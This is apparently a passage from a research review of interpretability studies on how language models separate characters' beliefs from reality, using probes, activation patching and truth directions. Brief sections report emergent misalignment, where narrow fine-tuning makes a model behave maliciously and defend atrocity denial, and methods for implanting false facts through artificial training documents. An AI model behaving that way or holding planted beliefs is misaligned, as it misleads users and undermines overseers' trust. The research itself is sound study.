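Another control is to have the probe pick the character's belief from several possibilities. If Anna's cup is red and she missed the repainting, she may think it is blue, green or yellow, so the cup's real color and the fact that she missed the repainting don't determine her belief. It would also help to test the probe on texts that state the belief outright. Steele and colleagues found that changing whom a character saw painting flipped the model's answer in 99 percent of cases when the model had to infer the belief, but made almost no difference when the text stated it. A probe that works on both inferred and stated beliefs is therefore unlikely to be detecting only who saw what.

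Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, ran the experiment closest to the music control. They studied four models that take images as well as text, using a grid world where two agents hold levers that open gates and a third has to pass through. In some scenarios the third agent never crosses, whether or not the others could have seen it cross. Probes reached accuracies of 78 to 94 percent. However, the label they call belief is whether an agent saw the crossing. The scenarios therefore separate whether an agent saw the crossing from whether it happened, but not from whether the agent believes it happened.

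The models' own answers to the same question were much less accurate than the probes. When the crossing happened out of the agent's view, the four models gave the correct answer, that the agent had not seen it, only 2 to 31 percent of the time. They mostly answered according to whether the crossing had happened, even though their activations contained information about who could see it.

Even a probe that passed all these tests might be detecting something that isn't specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues' comparison with photographs and computer code suggests that some of the signal may mark any representation that no longer matches the present, not only a character's belief.

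### What the order of layers can show

Bortoletto and colleagues found the most direct probe evidence that a model computes the facts of a story before the characters' beliefs. If the order they found is right, it counts against the idea that the model computes the facts from Noor's belief at the final token, because the earlier layers there would not contain her belief.

It is difficult, though, to show that the belief is absent from those layers. Bortoletto and colleagues' probes of the early layers scored below 50 percent on the belief label, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to overfitting, and when they cut training to fewer than ten steps on one model, accuracy returned to chance. They also report that Zhu and colleagues' code had raised all scores below 50 percent to 50. Part of the cause may be that these probes can only add up signals. If such a probe trains on three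 of the four versions of a story, the sum that fits those three gives the wrong answer for the fourth. The low scores show that a simple probe failed in the early layers, but the information could still be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

The order also doesn't show that the model uses the fact to compute the belief. The model has to account for whether Noor saw the swap only when it judges the statement from her point of view, not when it judges it against reality. This extra step could make the belief label readable later even if the model had followed Noor's perspective from the beginning and never used the milk's present state.

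Both studies probed only the final token. The model had processed the whole story by then and may have computed the real state of the milk at the word "almond". If so, the layers at the final token would show the order in which the model retrieves or compares information. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) describes this kind of retrieval, in which the model looks back to information about what one character could see of another.

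The answer also depends on how researchers measure depth. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the ten best heads for belief are all in layer 10, while the ten best for reality are in layers 13 to 15, the opposite order from Bortoletto and colleagues' results. The two findings are compatible because the best head for a label need not be the first to carry it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a probe can score highly at a layer that only passes on information from much earlier layers, so it uses the layer where the probe's score rises fastest. By that measure, truthfulness appears at layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B and at layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, so a depth found in one model may not apply to another.

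Later studies give only partial support. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) probed attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a video model, and could read a character's belief from the middle layers onward but not from the initial layers. This agrees with the part of the order that concerns beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) found the reverse in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, where information about people's beliefs, desires and intentions was concentrated in shallow layers, including the first four. Its tests include negotiations, in which people often say what they want. Shallow layers might be enough when the text states the answer, while inferring a belief like Noor's might take more layers. That would reconcile the results, but confirming it would require comparing stated and inferred beliefs in the same model.

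Testing for dependence requires changing the reality information in an early layer and checking whether the belief probe's output changes in later layers. Zhu and colleagues came close when they pushed the model away from reality, but they measured the effect on its answers rather than on the belief probe. The attention heads where they could best read reality also come after the layer where belief was easiest to read, and by then the model may already have computed what Noor believes.

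## What interventions show about where belief and reality separate

Five recent studies changed models' activations, which probes only read, and observed the effect on the models' answers. Together they give a fairly detailed picture of how a model answers a question about a character who holds a false belief.

The examples below use one story, which is enough to explain nearly all of the interventions. Anna paints a cup blue, and Ben paints a bowl green. Anna then leaves the room, and Ben repaints the cup red. The researchers' stories are about restaurant drinks, painted objects, food trucks and library books, but they have the same structure.

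Most of the experiments copy part of the activations from one text into another. If P picks out the part to copy and I leaves a list of numbers unchanged, the new activations are

h(new) = P h(second text) + (I − P) h(first text)

P can select the whole activation at a token or only a few directions in it. A successful copy of only a few directions shows more precisely what the model was using.

### Looking back for the colour

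Without the repainting, the cup is blue and the bowl is green. Prakash et al. studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answers questions such as "What colour does Anna believe the cup is?" They found that the model retrieves the answer in two steps, using a mechanism they call a *lookback*.

In a lookback, the model copies a label to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some stored information. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model may need that information. An attention head at the later token matches the pointer with the address and fetches the stored information.

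The labels record order of appearance. Anna is the first character, the cup is the first object and blue is the first colour. Ben, the bowl and green are all second. The model then answers the question about Anna and the cup as follows:

1. While reading the story, it places the labels "first character" and "first object" at the word "blue", next to the label "first colour".
2. When the question mentions Anna and the cup, their labels reach the final token. Attention matches them with the labels at "blue" and brings back the label "first colour", but not yet the word.
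3. The model uses "first colour" as a new pointer, looks back at "blue" again and fetches the word itself.

The best evidence for the separate steps comes from an experiment that copied activations from one text into another and produced an answer that was correct for neither. Suppose the first text's answer to a question about Ben and the bowl is "green". In the second text, Ben paints the bowl white *before* Anna paints the cup yellow, so the answer is "white". The experimenters copied the final token's activations from the second text into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "white", so by that point the final token held the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "blue".

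"Blue" is wrong for both texts, but we should expect it if the final token was carrying the label "first colour". That label leads to "blue" in the first text and "white" in the second. A model that carried forward a colour word instead of a label would not make this mistake.

Anna may also know the colour of the bowl, but only if she saw Ben paint it. Prakash et al. told the model to answer "unknown" when a character had no way of knowing, and added sentences such as "Anna can observe Ben's actions" to some of the texts. They then copied activations from a text in which Anna can see Ben into one in which she can't. Copying the activations of the visibility sentences changed the answer from "unknown" to "green", but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the question's activations worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets of activations were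 copied together.

This pattern suggests another lookback. The model seems to create a label for who can see whom, keep one copy at the visibility sentence and pass another to the question. If the experimenters change only one copy, the two no longer match. Prakash et al. could not determine what the model fetches when the copies match. It may fetch Ben's label, which would let it look up what Ben did. The experiments used only two characters, so they can't distinguish this from other possibilities.

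A more important limit for the question of belief and reality is that characters in the main stories never hold false beliefs. Each object has one colour, which never changes, and a character either knows it or doesn't. The experiments therefore show how the model tracks knowledge and ignorance, and the same word, "blue", gives both the fact and the belief. Prakash et al. report that the mechanism also operates in the BigToM stories, where a belief can be out of date.

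The mechanism may also be limited to capable models. Prakash et al. tested 15 models, and only three answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly both with and without the visibility sentences. The experiments used 80 pairs of stories at a time, and only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

### A shared format for the two colours

In the next example, Ben repaints the cup red, but Anna still thinks it is blue. Steele and colleagues looked for the smallest set of directions that controls the model's answer. They kept the model fixed and searched for directions where copying only those directions from another text changes the answer to that text's colour. They then tested the directions on texts that the search had not used.

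The swap described earlier used this method. It replaced one small component with its counterpart from a text about red, which changed the answer about Anna from "blue" to "red". Steele and colleagues call that component the *value slot*. They tested whether the model fills the slot the same way when the text states Anna's belief as when the model has to infer it from what she saw.

The models represent inferred beliefs in much the same form as stated ones, although an inferred belief takes an extra step because the answer depends on what the character saw. In models that had only been pre-trained, directions found with either kind of belief also controlled the other kind, at 74 to 97 percent of their full effect. The two sets of directions had eight dimensions each and shared about three. Transfer was less even in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where directions from stated beliefs had only 47 percent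 of their full effect when applied to inferred beliefs, while directions from inferred beliefs had 89 percent when applied to stated ones.

A character's stated belief can conflict with what she later sees. Steele and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini texts that stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described somebody repainting it. If the character saw the repainting, the model reported the new colour 91 percent of the time. If she didn't, it reported the originally stated colour 84 percent of the time. The test measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show how the model resolved the conflict internally.

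The value slot was not specific to beliefs. Directions that controlled the answer about Anna also controlled the answer about the real cup, with 89 to 95 percent of their full effect, in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The result held at five depths in a 7-billion-parameter model and when the texts were about materials instead of colours.

The experiment shows that the model encodes the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believes it to be along the same directions, but not that the two compete for a single storage place. In "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", the two colours are at different words, and the experimenters changed the activations at whichever word was relevant to the question. Changing only the activations at "blue" might well leave the model's answer about reality unchanged, but the transfer test doesn't check this.

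### Choosing a frame at the question

If the colours have the same format, something other than their format must determine which one the model reports. Steele and colleagues found it at the end of the question and called it the *router*.

Their experiment starts with a question that doesn't mention Anna's belief. In the text, Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, and the model completes "The cup is" with "red". The experimenters then copy a small component from a text about a different object, such as "Anna believes the bowl is green", into the final token of the question. If that component carried a colour, the answer should become "green", but it became "blue" in every case. The component made the model report the colour Anna believed the cup was instead of its real colour, without transferring the colour from the other text.

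In the reverse experiment, a component from a text about the real colour of another object changed the answer to "Anna thinks the cup is" from "blue" to "red", again in every case. But the two components are not interchangeable. Using the belief component to select reality, or the reality component to select belief, recovered at most 28 percent of the effect and usually much less. The cosine between their most closely matched directions was 0.19 to 0.28, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

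To check that the models normally use these components, Steele and colleagues also removed them from ordinary runs without copying anything in.

| Model | Question | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing the wrong component, or a random one of the same size, made little difference. This is strong evidence that the models use these directions to choose between the two colours. In one control, copying a belief component into a question already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the Qwen models' answers. The component probably carries some unwanted information from the text it came from.

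When the question didn't specify Anna's belief or reality, the models gave the real colour 75 to 100 percent of the time. This alone is weak evidence that they represent reality first, because someone who writes "The cup is" without mentioning Anna normally means the cup's real colour, so that colour is also the best prediction of how the text continues.

Results also depended on model size. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to work out reliably what a character believed from what she had seen, while three with 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B's score of 87 percent overstates its ability, because its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who had painted last, so it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned.

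Some of the change between 3 and 7 billion parameters comes from the prompt. With four worked examples before the question, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87 percent regardless of order. The examples led the model to use a shortcut that depended on the order of the sentences, and did not help it distinguish a stated belief from a stated fact.

Prompting also explains a result that seemed to favour the facts-first view. Models that have only been pre-trained tend to give the real colour when asked what one character thinks another believes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 9 percent of these questions correctly. When the prompt spelled out the two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks Ben believes, its accuracy rose to 99 percent, and the 14-billion-parameter version reached 100 percent. These models could work out the belief, so their earlier wrong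 answers don't show that the real colour had kept them from doing so.

### Is reality one frame among several?

Anna's belief is only one of the contexts in which the cup can have another colour. A text might also say that the cup is green in a painting, was white last year or would be brown "if things were different". Formal semanticists treat these contexts separately because they follow different logical rules. Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces explains them all by the same operation, in which a sentence opens a context and assigns values inside it. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested which description fits language models better.

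They searched for directions that controlled the colour in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them unchanged to the others. They measured the result as

transfer = (rate in other contexts − random rate) / (rate in own context − random rate)

so that 0 is no better than random directions and 1 is as good as directions found for that context. Before the tests, they chose 0.7 as the level that would count as a shared mechanism. The Qwen model scored 0.73, the Pythia model 0.89 and the Falcon3 model 0.71. Directions found with the past tense also worked for the future, which the search had not included. Paintings were a partial exception, since directions found with them transferred less well.

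Directions found with hypotheticals worked about as well for beliefs as for the other contexts. If models had a special mechanism for minds, we would expect those directions to work poorly for beliefs. However, these transfer tests used models of about 3 billion parameters, and the same team found that models of this size often can't distinguish a belief from reality. Two of the three scores are also only just above the threshold.

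In tests with larger models, the nested context "Anna used to believe the cup was blue" had its own router, and the router for Anna's present belief had no effect on it. The directions for the colour still transferred at 90 percent or more. So a model seems to reuse the format for values but form a new router for each combination of contexts. Possibility was an exception, because after "Anna might believe the cup is blue" and a statement that she actually believes it is red, the models often answered "red" both for what she might believe and for what she actually believes.

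Steele and colleagues conclude that reality is one of the frames a router selects, not a separate standard of truth to which the model compares everything else. The removal experiment supports them, because questions about reality needed their own component just as questions about belief did. But reality has a special position as the default. These texts also always label the real colour, as in "In reality the cup is red", so a defender of the viewpoint position could say that the router is selecting between Anna's viewpoint and the narrator's.

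A fairer test would leave the cup's real colour unstated. The text could mention only that Ben's brush had red paint on it and that the cup later left a red ring on the table. If the same reality router then selected "red", it would be selecting something the model had inferred about the story's world. Steele and colleagues made their models infer beliefs in this way, but they stated the facts outright in the router tests.

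Another experiment in the companion paper shows that a change in a model's answer may tell us little about what else has changed. The text gave a cup's colour and a rule for who gets it, for example that blue and green cups go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. In the Qwen model, one set of directions changed the reported colour in every case but never changed who got the cup. Another set always changed who got the cup but changed the reported colour in only 32 percent of cases. The two effects were less distinct in Falcon3, where the directions for reporting the colour also changed the recipient in 49 percent of cases.

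Both sets act on the same colour word, so the model's stated answer about the cup can conflict with its inferences from the cup's colour. Nearly all other intervention studies in this area measure only the model's stated answers. Their interventions could therefore change the answer about Anna's belief without changing the model's prediction of what she will do next. The cup experiment used a single rule, and nobody has yet repeated it with beliefs and actions.

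### Detecting that a belief is out of date

The router responds to the question, but a model also has to determine from the story whether Anna's information is still current. Sahin and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads.

The difficulty is that a story in which Anna misses the repainting usually has a different answer from one in which she sees it. A head that affects the answer might respond to her missing the change or just fetch a colour. The experimenters separated the two with pairs of texts like these:

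| Text | First coat | Second coat | Does Anna see the second coat? | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Blue | Red | No | Blue |
| B | Red | Blue | Yes | Blue |

Both answers are "blue", but Anna's belief is out of date only in text A. If a head carries the signal "use the old colour", copying its output from A into B should make the model answer "red", the old colour in B. The answer would stay "blue" if the head carries the colour itself. A second kind of pair changes only the colours.

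The two tests picked out mostly different heads. Those that signal *divergence*, meaning that a representation no longer matches the current state, were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetch the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The team then scored each head's effect using pairs in which both things changed. These scores correlated at 0.81 with the divergence scores and 0.72 with the answer scores, but at 0.98 with the sum of the two, as we would expect if the two groups do different jobs and their effects add up. In Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with the sum was 0.99.

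Sahin and colleagues ran the same tests on the photographs and copied Python lists described earlier. The up-to-date counterpart of a copied list was a second name for the original list, and so always gives the list's current values. Divergence scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 across the three kinds of text.

The signals themselves also transferred, though not equally well. The experimenters measured how the average output of 22 divergence heads differed between outdated and current cases. Adding the difference measured on beliefs to questions about beliefs shifted the wrong answer's score, relative to the right one, by 20.9 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). The difference from photographs shifted it by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. In the other direction, the difference from beliefs had 68 percent of the full effect on photographs and 36 percent on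 code.

The divergence signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads' attention. When a character's belief was out of date, those heads originally gave 11.5 percent of their attention to the old value and 3.5 percent to the current one. Subtracting the divergence direction caused the current value to receive more attention than the old one. But the model still answered 94 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 97 percent before, so attention is evidently only one of the ways it arrives at the old value. Adding the direction when the character was up to date had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 93 to 64 percent.

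### Does divergence require a comparison with the world?

A model could produce this signal by comparing Anna's belief with the real colour, as the name suggests, or just by representing that she had left the room. The comparison would be good evidence for the facts-first view, because the model would then need the real colour to answer a question about her belief.

In one experiment with code, the program copied a list and then changed one element of the original. A question could be about the changed element or about one that was still the same in both lists. The divergence heads' outputs depended on whether the question was about the copy, even when the element was the same in both lists. Once the researchers controlled for this, whether the element differed had no significant effect. By analogy, if Anna leaves a blue cup and a white saucer and Ben repaints only the cup, the heads would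 also respond to a question about the saucer.

So the signal may be a comparison of two whole scenes or a record that Anna has stopped receiving updates, but it is probably not a comparison of the two values in question. The association was modest. The experiments can't separate these explanations because something changes in every text. A control would be a story in which Anna leaves and nobody repaints anything. If the divergence heads still respond, they are tracking her access to events, which is enough to derive her belief without the cup's present colour. If they don't, the model must have used what happened after she left.

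Sahin and colleagues do not equate divergence with a truth direction. An old photograph of a blue cup and a copied list both produce the divergence signal, though neither is a false statement. The divergence signal and a truth direction could still overlap for beliefs. A simple test would be to fit a truth direction on statements about cities and check whether it changes the divergence heads' effect.

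The stories also never offer more than two plausible answers. When Ben paints the cup blue and then red, the rule "use the old value" is enough to find what Anna believes. If he had painted it blue, then green, then red, and Anna had seen only the first two coats, there would be two old values and only green would be right, so a general preference for earlier information would no longer work. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish such a preference from a true pointer. Their tests of belief use only three story templates.

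### When the fact comes from training

In all of these stories, the text supplies the real colour, but the model has to recall background facts. For example, a story might say that Anna believes hydrogen has atomic number 3 without giving the real number, 1.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes experiments on other models, runs them and checks the results. The system tested models on 227 facts by asking for each fact with no other context, by stating someone's false belief and asking what is true "in reality", and by stating the same belief and asking what that person thinks. It then searched for attention heads that mattered for the last two questions but not for the first.

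In Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, a handful of heads made most of the difference.

| Heads switched off | Questions about the person's belief | Questions about reality after a stated false belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Scores of 34 and 21 percent mean the model usually preferred the wrong answer. Switching off the layer 4 head tended to make it give the fact when asked about the belief, while switching off the three later heads made it repeat the belief when asked about the fact. Switching off random heads had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed.

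The layer 4 head may just be copying, since the text states that Anna believes the number is 3. The later heads' task is harder because they must favour a recalled fact over a different answer in the text. This would explain why the belief heads come before the reality heads here, the opposite of the order that Bortoletto and colleagues found with their probes.

It would also explain the order in which Pythia-1B learned the two abilities. The model could report stated beliefs well by training step 2,000, but its ability to give the fact despite a stated false belief developed gradually over the remaining 141,000 steps. Rivière and colleagues found that answers about facts improved before answers about beliefs, but in their tests the facts were in the story and the model had to infer the beliefs. The order appears to depend on which answer is easier to get from the text.

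The division between one head for belief and three for reality does not hold for every model. The smaller Pythia-410M answered 85 percent of questions about reality correctly but only 46 percent of those about stated beliefs, which is below chance. In Pythia-2.8B, a single head still controlled the answer about belief, but the search needed a group of 25 to control the answer about reality. On a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 gave the fact correctly every time but the person's belief only 49 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 can surely repeat a stated number, so, as with the KaBLE questions, it may be giving the true answer because it has learned to correct mistakes.

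### How the mechanisms could fit together

The router and the divergence heads probably have different functions. Steele and colleagues changed only whether the question was about Anna or reality, while Sahin and colleagues changed only whether she saw the repainting. To answer correctly, a model has to detect both that the question is about Anna and that her information is old.

Lookbacks could connect the divergence signal and the router. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the current value and that a lookback then fetches the selected value. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they have not tested the connection at the level of attention. All three teams have worked with versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so researchers should be able to look for the three mechanisms in one model. They could remove the router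 for Anna's belief and see whether the divergence heads still affected the answer.

There is good evidence, at least in short texts, that models separate belief from reality when they produce an answer. In the router experiments and in Pythia-1B, switching off one small component ruined the answers about belief and left most of the answers about reality intact, or the reverse. There is less evidence for a shared format, which Steele and colleagues tested only with values that the text supplies. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the recalled atomic number of hydrogen takes the same form inside the model as the false number in the text.

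None of the five studies changed the real colour inside a model and checked whether Anna's belief changed with it. If the account by Prakash et al. extends to repainted cups, her belief should stay the same, because the model would fetch "blue" from the event she took part in. But the text describes no such event for most of what people believe. For those beliefs, like the earlier one about the oak table, a model may look up the current state, in which case changing that state would also change the belief.

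## Whether playing a character changes what the model represents as true

When a model playing Aristotle says that the Earth doesn't move, experimenters can't tell from its answer whether it still represents the Earth as moving, so they look for that representation in its activations.

### Finding a truth direction

The usual tool for this is a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in Llama-2 models, using short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To find where in the model to look, they gave the 13-billion-parameter version a true statement that Toronto is in Canada and a false one that Chicago is, then copied activations from the true statement into the false one. Copying at the city's name changed whether the model labelled the statement true, presumably because this changed the city. Copying at the final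 token, where the model had already computed its answer, also changed the label. Between these two positions, the activations on the statement's last word and full stop seemed to hold information about whether the whole statement was true.

Marks and Tegmark read the activations at that point and took the difference between two averages:

w = mean activation for true statements − mean activation for false statements

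A new statement's score is the weighted sum w·h, where h is its activation. The more common method, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. If truth overlaps with some other property, the boundary tilts to avoid that property, and the resulting direction may classify well even if the model doesn't use it. Marks and Tegmark tested both methods by finding directions from statements about cities and adding them to the activations for false Spanish translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled these statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers.

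A direction like this might only track how likely a statement is as a piece of text. Negated statements help rule this out, because likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama-2-70B assigns a higher probability to France than to any other country. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements. In the larger models, by contrast, probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified over 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

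The direction comes from training, possibly because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, as Ravfogel and colleagues argue. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B ranked true statements above false ones every time, but did little better than chance after the experimenters replaced the model's parameters with random numbers. More capable models have more consistent directions. Probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

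Raw scores aren't comparable between models, so Sturgeon and colleagues convert them to a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − mean for false statements) / (mean for true statements − mean for false statements)

The average false statement in the calibration set scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The *lift* of a claim is the change in its calibrated score when the experimenters alter the model.

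### Fifteen people from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 personas. Ten are real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a language model write 120 false claims that the persona would probably have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that it would have rejected. For Darwin, the first set includes the claim that light waves travel through an aether. The second might include the claim that whales are fish, which naturalists had abandoned long before Darwin's death in 1882. Both sets are false by modern knowledge, so a difference between their scores can't be due to one set being true and the other false.

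The experimenters induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, described the persona's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the persona's life without naming the persona.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training used a longer procedure called Open Character Training. It starts from a short document describing the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit the document over its own usual answers, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

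For comparison, the study examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave maliciously in many unrelated situations.

The model took on the characters. It answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character every time with the system prompt, 98.4 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning, and about 50 percent of the time with the biographical facts.

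To test commitment, the experimenters wrote a false claim as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model defended the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim and counted how often the model reasoned from it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
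| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the second column measure slightly different things. The +0.05 for persona fine-tuning is the rise for claims the persona believed. The +0.124 for character training is how much more such claims rose than the matched ones, measured at layer 30. At layer 56 that difference is +0.201, and the equivalent difference for persona fine-tuning is close to zero. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Ordinary factual falsehoods rose by 0.01 in the same model, so the training did not make it represent falsehoods in general as true.

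The misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, including plain factual errors, and Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test partly measures a general tendency not to back down. A model's defence of a claim is therefore weak evidence that it represents the claim as true. The personas were more selective. The model defended the matched claims, which the persona would have rejected, 0.5 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning and 13.5 percent of the time after character training.

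The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. When the experimenters fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number they had used to train the misaligned model, it defended her false beliefs 3.3 percent of the time, while the misaligned model defended its claims 45.8 percent of the time.

The size of the shift from character training is much less certain than its existence. The training rotates the truth direction, and at layer 56 the new direction has an average cosine of only 0.40 with the old one. A probe retrained on the altered model gives the gap of +0.201, the original probe gives +0.04, and the original direction with a new calibration gives +0.39. All three gaps are positive, but the largest is about ten times the smallest.

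### Why the persona's errors score higher

After persona fine-tuning, the false claims that the persona believed scored +0.43 on average. This is below the midpoint between false and true, and well below the +0.86 for claims that are true today and that the persona would also have accepted. But it is well above 0, which is some evidence against the idea that role-play changes only what the model says.

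Most of that distance is unrelated to the persona. Fine-tuning raised the score by only 0.05, so the same claims must have scored about +0.38 before it. An outdated scientific theory is evidently harder for the probe to classify as false than a sentence that puts Denver in Vietnam.

Taking on a persona does, however, separate the false claims the persona believed from the matched falsehoods. The two score about the same in the unaltered model. When the model takes on a persona, raw scores fall in every category, but they fall least for the false claims the persona believed. At layer 30, persona fine-tuning lowered scores by 1.67 for the matched falsehoods and 1.00 for the period's true claims, but by only 0.07 for the false claims the persona believed. Under both fine-tuning and the system prompt, scores for these claims fell less than scores for the matched falsehoods for all 15 personas.

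The model may have partly adopted the persona's beliefs. There is some evidence for this at the level of individual claims, because the fine-tuned models were more likely to defend claims with higher scores. They defended about 7 percent of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above it. But a model that had adopted the beliefs of someone living before the 1850s should also give lower scores to modern truths that this person would have rejected, such as the germ theory of disease. Prompts, biographical facts and persona fine-tuning did not clearly lower these scores. Character training did on Llama, at least according to the retrained probe, and it made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Partial belief is therefore a reasonable description of character training but a poor one of ordinary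 role-play.

Another possibility is that the model represents what Darwin would accept, and that this affects the truth score. A linear probe distinguished claims a persona believed from the matched claims with 95.2 percent accuracy, although differences in wording may account for some of that. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe isn't just detecting what the persona would accept. But a persona could still affect the truth score by shifting the claims it accepts along both directions.

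The scores could also reflect how plausible a claim is in its context. A sentence about the aether fits better in a text full of Victorian science than in a modern textbook. The biographical facts provide a test of this. On Llama, facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of false claim, in raw units. Facts taken at random from the other personas' lives produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia-style text about unrelated subjects produced a gap of 0.33. About three-quarters of the effect appeared without the right person, which suggests that any old-fashioned context might raise the scores of old-fashioned errors. But in Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

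Marks and Tegmark's results don't exclude this explanation either. Their direction for likely text classified truth poorly, but adding it to Llama-2-13B's activations still made the model label false statements as true, with a score of 0.70 on the scale from 0 to 1. For prompts and light fine-tuning, plausibility in context probably explains more of the gap than belief does, at least on Llama. Models trained to make errors for one named speaker would allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can choose errors that are no more plausible than the matched claims.

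### Conversations that reverse the direction

Much larger changes can happen within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers already filled in. They read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", scored both answers with a truth probe, and added up the differences:

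margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual to the probe than the true ones.

In the simplest case, the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers. After this short exchange, the margin for basic science questions became negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples when they trained the probes for their other experiments, so that the new direction would identify the true answer on opposite days too.

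Even this direction reversed in some conversations. In one, the assistant begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about these claims but had hardly changed for general science. The accuracy of Gemma's answers fell from 78 percent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general science. Gemma had not written the assistant's side of this conversation, so reading a transcript was enough to produce the change.

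In another transcript, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the representations swing back and forth as the model takes each side. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief, and a belief that reversed with every change of speaker would be odd. Consciousness is a poor subject for measuring truth because people disagree about the right answers, but the swings don't depend on who is right.

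Content that was clearly fiction had much less effect. The model's representations of the relevant facts barely changed after it wrote a story, at a user's request, about a civilisation inside the Sun. This resembles what Steele and colleagues found with frames. A story is labelled as separate from reality, whereas a conversation about chakras has no such label, and its claims may go into the default frame.

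It isn't clear why these reversals are so much larger than the shifts from historical personas. One likely reason is that the chakra conversation asserts the false claims, or something close to them, while a prompt describing Darwin never mentions the aether. Another is that Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in a user's message, which a model playing Darwin could judge without speaking as Darwin. This probably matters less, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. Model size matters too, since the smallest Gemma model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a handful of conversations, so it is hard to tell how often such reversals occur.

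### Facts that experimenters implant

If asserting a claim in the context is enough to raise its score along a truth direction, a high score may reflect only that assertion. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts, mainly through either a persuasive system prompt chosen from 20 candidates or fine-tuning on 40,000 artificial documents that presupposed the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

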